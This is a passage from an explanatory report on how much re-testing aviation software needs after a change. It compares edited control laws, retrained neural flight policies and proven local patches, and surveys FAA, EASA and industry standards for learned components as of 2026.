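The counts are much weaker evidence about how the risks compare. The 28 near-collisions came from only 10 encounters, so they aren't independent. If both systems were equally likely to produce such encounters, a split at least as uneven as 10 to 22 would happen about 5 percent of the time. The simulation also assumed obedient pilots and noise-free sensors. In one case Lee and colleagues couldn't tell how the aircraft would have reached their starting positions.

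The experiment also compared two separately designed systems, neither of them a neural network, rather than two versions of one controller. A small repair might be harder to test this way, because the two versions' scores cancel until a run reaches a state where their commands differ. Until then, the search has no guidance toward such a state. Starting the runs near the repaired states, or adding a reward for differences between the commands, might help.

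### Limiting the re-test of a control law

Most civil aircraft software follows DO-178C, a 2011 standard from the American body RTCA. It requires engineers to link each requirement to the code that implements it and the tests that check it. After a change, they follow these links in a change-impact analysis to find what they need to recheck.

The Hornet's software predates DO-178C, but its spin-mode threshold makes a good example. Raising the threshold from 0.3 to 0.75 inches would lead to an analysis like this:

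1. The engineer identifies the requirement for engaging spin recovery mode and the line of code that compares the stick's movement with the threshold.
2. That line sets a flag, so the engineer lists every routine that reads the flag, including those that drop the sideslip feedback.
3. The engineer checks whether the edit affects timing or memory. Replacing one number with another normally doesn't.
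4. The team reruns the tests linked to those routines and keeps the earlier results for the rest.

For example, if the nosewheel steering code uses nothing that depends on spin mode, its earlier tests are still valid, because the same code with the same inputs will give the same outputs.

The analysis can miss a connection that runs through the aircraft instead of the software, such as the sideways force on the Hornet's stick. So the Navy had good reason to fly spot checks across all configurations, even though the final edits were small.

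### Limiting the re-test of a learned policy

Retraining a policy changes its weights but not the code that multiplies inputs by them. A change-impact analysis therefore finds no code to retest, but the new weights can alter any command, so every requirement on the policy must be verified again. DO-178C covers data that change a program's behaviour without changing its code, such as a gain table. However, an engineer can tell which flight conditions use a given gain, while the same is not usually possible for a weight.

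The training data need a new review too. In a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asia-Pacific aviation authorities, EASA (2026) points out that a learned model's behaviour can't be separated from its data and learning process. Adding failures to a training set changes how well it represents ordinary flight. TaxiNet did worse overall after further training on extra images of one intersection.

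An engineer could justify a smaller re-test by proving that the repair barely changes the controller's commands. Suppose a verification tool shows that the new elevator command stays within 0.05° of the old one throughout normal flight, and suppose a difference of that size can change the touchdown load by at most 0.1 g. Landings that previously reached up to 2.5 g would then still meet the 2.6 g limit. The second condition is harder to prove because small differences can build up over many control steps. The tool also has to analyse the old and new networks together. If it bounds each command separately and finds that both lie between 2° and 4°, it can show only that they differ by at most 2°.

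Splitting the system into parts can also reduce the amount of re-testing. If only the vision network has been retrained, the tests of a handwritten steering law remain valid as long as the network's new position errors stay within the range those tests covered. Tests of a runtime monitor remain valid if the monitor and fallback are unchanged, though the new policy may trigger the monitor more often.

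For most retrained policies, repeating all the simulations is probably simpler. Simulating three million two-minute landings would take about 10 hours on 1,000 processors, each running at ten times real time. Limiting the re-test matters more for flight tests and expert reviews, which cost far more to repeat.

A limited re-test is much easier to justify when the patch is proven to be local. If the proof shows that every command outside the patched cells is unchanged, any old landing that never entered those cells would repeat exactly under the same gusts. The engineer can search the old logs for landings that did enter a patched cell and rerun only those.

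The logs also limit how much harm the patch could do:

new failure probability ≤ old failure probability + chance of entering a patched cell

If none of 3 million logged landings entered a patched cell, then with 95 percent confidence the chance that a landing enters one is below about one in a million. The patch can't have raised the failure probability by more than that, even if it fails every time it acts. This bound depends on the gust model and on the real software matching the software in the proof.

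The patching tool becomes part of the safety case. DO-178C requires engineers to qualify a tool, which means showing that it can be trusted, when it replaces a check and nobody verifies its output. EASA takes a similar approach to AI-based tools. A separate program that checks the finished patch would reduce the need to trust the patching tool.

| Change | Evidence that can stand | What needs testing again | Basis for the limit |
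|---|---|---|---|
| Edited control law | Tests of code that the edit can't affect | Affected code, and the closed loop in affected manoeuvres | Links between requirements, code and tests |
| Retrained policy | Tests of unchanged surrounding software | All of the policy's behaviour | None, unless a proof limits how far the commands moved |
| Proven local patch | Runs that never enter a patched cell | Runs that do, and the patch's own code | Proof that other commands are identical |

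### What the FAA and EASA require

As of late 2026, the binding rules are mostly the general ones for changing a certified aircraft. American and European law both class a change as minor if it has no appreciable effect on airworthiness. Any other change is major, and the applicant has to show that the changed aircraft still meets the safety requirements. These rules would apply to new network weights as they do to new code. The FAA and EASA accept DO-178C, which isn't law, as one way to show that software complies.

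The EU's AI Act, which came into force in August 2024, is also binding. Its duties take effect in phases, and it applies to aircraft through an amendment to the EU's basic aviation law. EASA is still writing the detailed specifications that would implement it in aviation. The agency published its first proposal, NPA 2025-07, in November 2025. Unmanned Airspace's *EASA opens consultation on AI in aviation* reports that the proposal covers supervised and unsupervised learning, with reinforcement learning to follow, so it doesn't yet cover the method used to train most learned flight policies. A second proposal, due in 2026, was to incorporate the specifications into the rules for particular kinds of aviation, but EASA's September paper doesn't list it among the agency's recent work.

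EASA's latest final guidance is Issue 2 of its Concept Paper, from March 2024, which covers systems that assist people or work with them under supervision. In June 2026, EASA released a draft of Issue 3 that extends the guidance to reinforcement learning and to systems that operate with little or no human involvement (EASA, 2026). Comments on the draft closed on 12 August.

The September paper warns that learned systems may be sensitive to model updates, and lists configuration control (tracking exactly which version is in use) and change management among the matters that need evidence. It also suggests that authorities ask whether the evidence covers abnormal and edge-case conditions, but it sets no test that a retrained model has to pass. *EASA Artificial Intelligence (AI) Roadmap*, which Waller presented in November 2025, includes uses such as visual landing and traffic detection, but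 no learned flight controller.

The FAA seems to have no rule specifically for changing a learned component. Its *Roadmap for Artificial Intelligence Safety Assurance* (2024) is a plan for developing assurance methods and doesn't impose requirements. The agency also pays for research. In *Towards Comprehensive Safety Assurance of a DAL A AI/ML-based Runway Alignment System* (2026), Paul, Prince and colleagues, mostly at GE, apply a method called Overarching Properties to a system that lines an aircraft up with a runway. DAL A is the strictest software level, for functions whose failure could be catastrophic.

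Under Overarching Properties, the applicant argues that the intended behaviour is right, that the system delivers it, and that anything extra in the system does no unacceptable harm. After retraining, the applicant would have to address regressions in the third argument. The report suggests how such an argument might work, but it isn't FAA policy.

The industry's own standard was probably still a draft in October 2026. SAE International, an engineering standards body, and its European counterpart EUROCAE are writing it together, as ARP6983 and ED-324. A draft went out for comment in August 2025, according to EUROCAE's *Open Consultation for ED-324* (2025). Slides from SAE International (2025) that month gave a target publication date of June 2026, while a EUROCAE list of deliverables gives 31 December 2026. In a 2026 conference keynote, *Assurance of Machine Learning in Aviation*, Kirov described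 the standard as still in development. Once it is published, the agencies must still decide whether to accept it as a way to comply.

### Extending the old methods or writing new ones

The FAA has made statements that support both sides of this dispute. The guiding principles in an FAA briefing (2024) include using as much existing regulation as possible and taking an incremental approach. But the FAA's *Technical Discipline* page on machine learning says that assuring such systems "cannot rely on traditional aviation design assurance".

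One argument for extending existing methods is that a trained network is still software. If its weights are frozen, the same inputs give the same command every time, and DO-178C can cover the program that computes the command. Safety assessments already use monitors and backups to deal with parts that sometimes fail. Starting again would also risk losing rules that engineers wrote in response to accidents.

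A frozen policy is not fundamentally non-deterministic, although EUROCAE's page for the joint committee describes AI systems that way. Non-determinism would be a strong objection if it were true of every learned controller. The objection is more reasonable for a policy that keeps learning in flight, like Ren and colleagues' drone controller.

The better argument for new methods is that code coverage, the DO-178C measure of how much of the code the tests have exercised, reveals little about how thoroughly a network has been tested. One uneventful landing runs almost every line of a network's arithmetic, so a team could reach nearly full coverage without ever simulating a bounce. SAE International's *Artificial Intelligence in Aeronautical Systems*, the joint committee's analysis of such gaps, set out to explain why existing standards can't be used reliably for AI. A research report from June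 2026, *Safety Assurance for Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning in Safety Critical Airborne Systems*, recommends new AI-specific standards and certification processes.

The two positions are compatible for much of the aircraft. Existing methods can cover the surrounding code, the monitor and the fallback, but the policy's behaviour needs other evidence, such as searches, failure estimates and proofs. A proven patch could fit into the existing system fairly easily, because its proof serves the same purpose as the links between requirements and code. Retraining has no accepted equivalent of those links, so a cautious authority would have good reason to treat each retrained policy as a new one.
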